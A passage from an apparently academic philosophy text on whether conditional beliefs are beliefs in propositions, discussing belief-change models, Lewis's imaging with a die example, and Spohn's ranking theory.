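These models don't rule out that a conditional belief is a belief in a proposition. Credences in two ordinary propositions can also vary separately, and a list of rules can include plain facts as well as conditionals. A defender of conditional propositions could also describe the same changes of mind using a larger set of possibilities. Dietrich and colleagues give the example of a sprinter whose confidence of winning rises from 25% to 75% after a sudden feeling of strength. This change isn't conditionalization if the model contains only the possibilities of winning and losing, but it can be if we add the possibility of feeling strong. However, the sprinter may never have imagined such a feeling,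 and would then have had no earlier credence in it. Dietrich and colleagues therefore treat the two descriptions as models of different phenomena.

The defender would also need the right kind of proposition. In Stalnaker's theory, the probability of a conditional follows an update rule that Lewis called imaging, which moves each world's probability to the nearest world where the antecedent is true. If three is the nearest low number to every high roll of the covered die, imaging on a low roll gives three a probability of 2/3 and two a probability of 1/6, whereas conditionalization gives each 1/3. Flaminio, Godo and Rosella (2025), in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities*, extend Lewis's result to a large class of conditionals. They include conditionalization in a broader family of imaging methods, in which a world's probability can be divided among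 several others. To match conditionalization, however, we have to divide it in proportion to the person's credences, which change when she learns something.

Spohn holds that conditional beliefs have no truth conditions, but he bases this mainly on Lewis's and Gärdenfors's proofs, not on the fact that ranks can represent such beliefs. The models add an account of how a person can keep, revise and use a conditional belief without a conditional proposition. So far the account covers only simple conditionals. In Spohn's model, "if Tweety is a penguin, it doesn't fly" has no rank of its own, so we can't use the subtraction rule to work out what someone should believe when supposing that this conditional holds.
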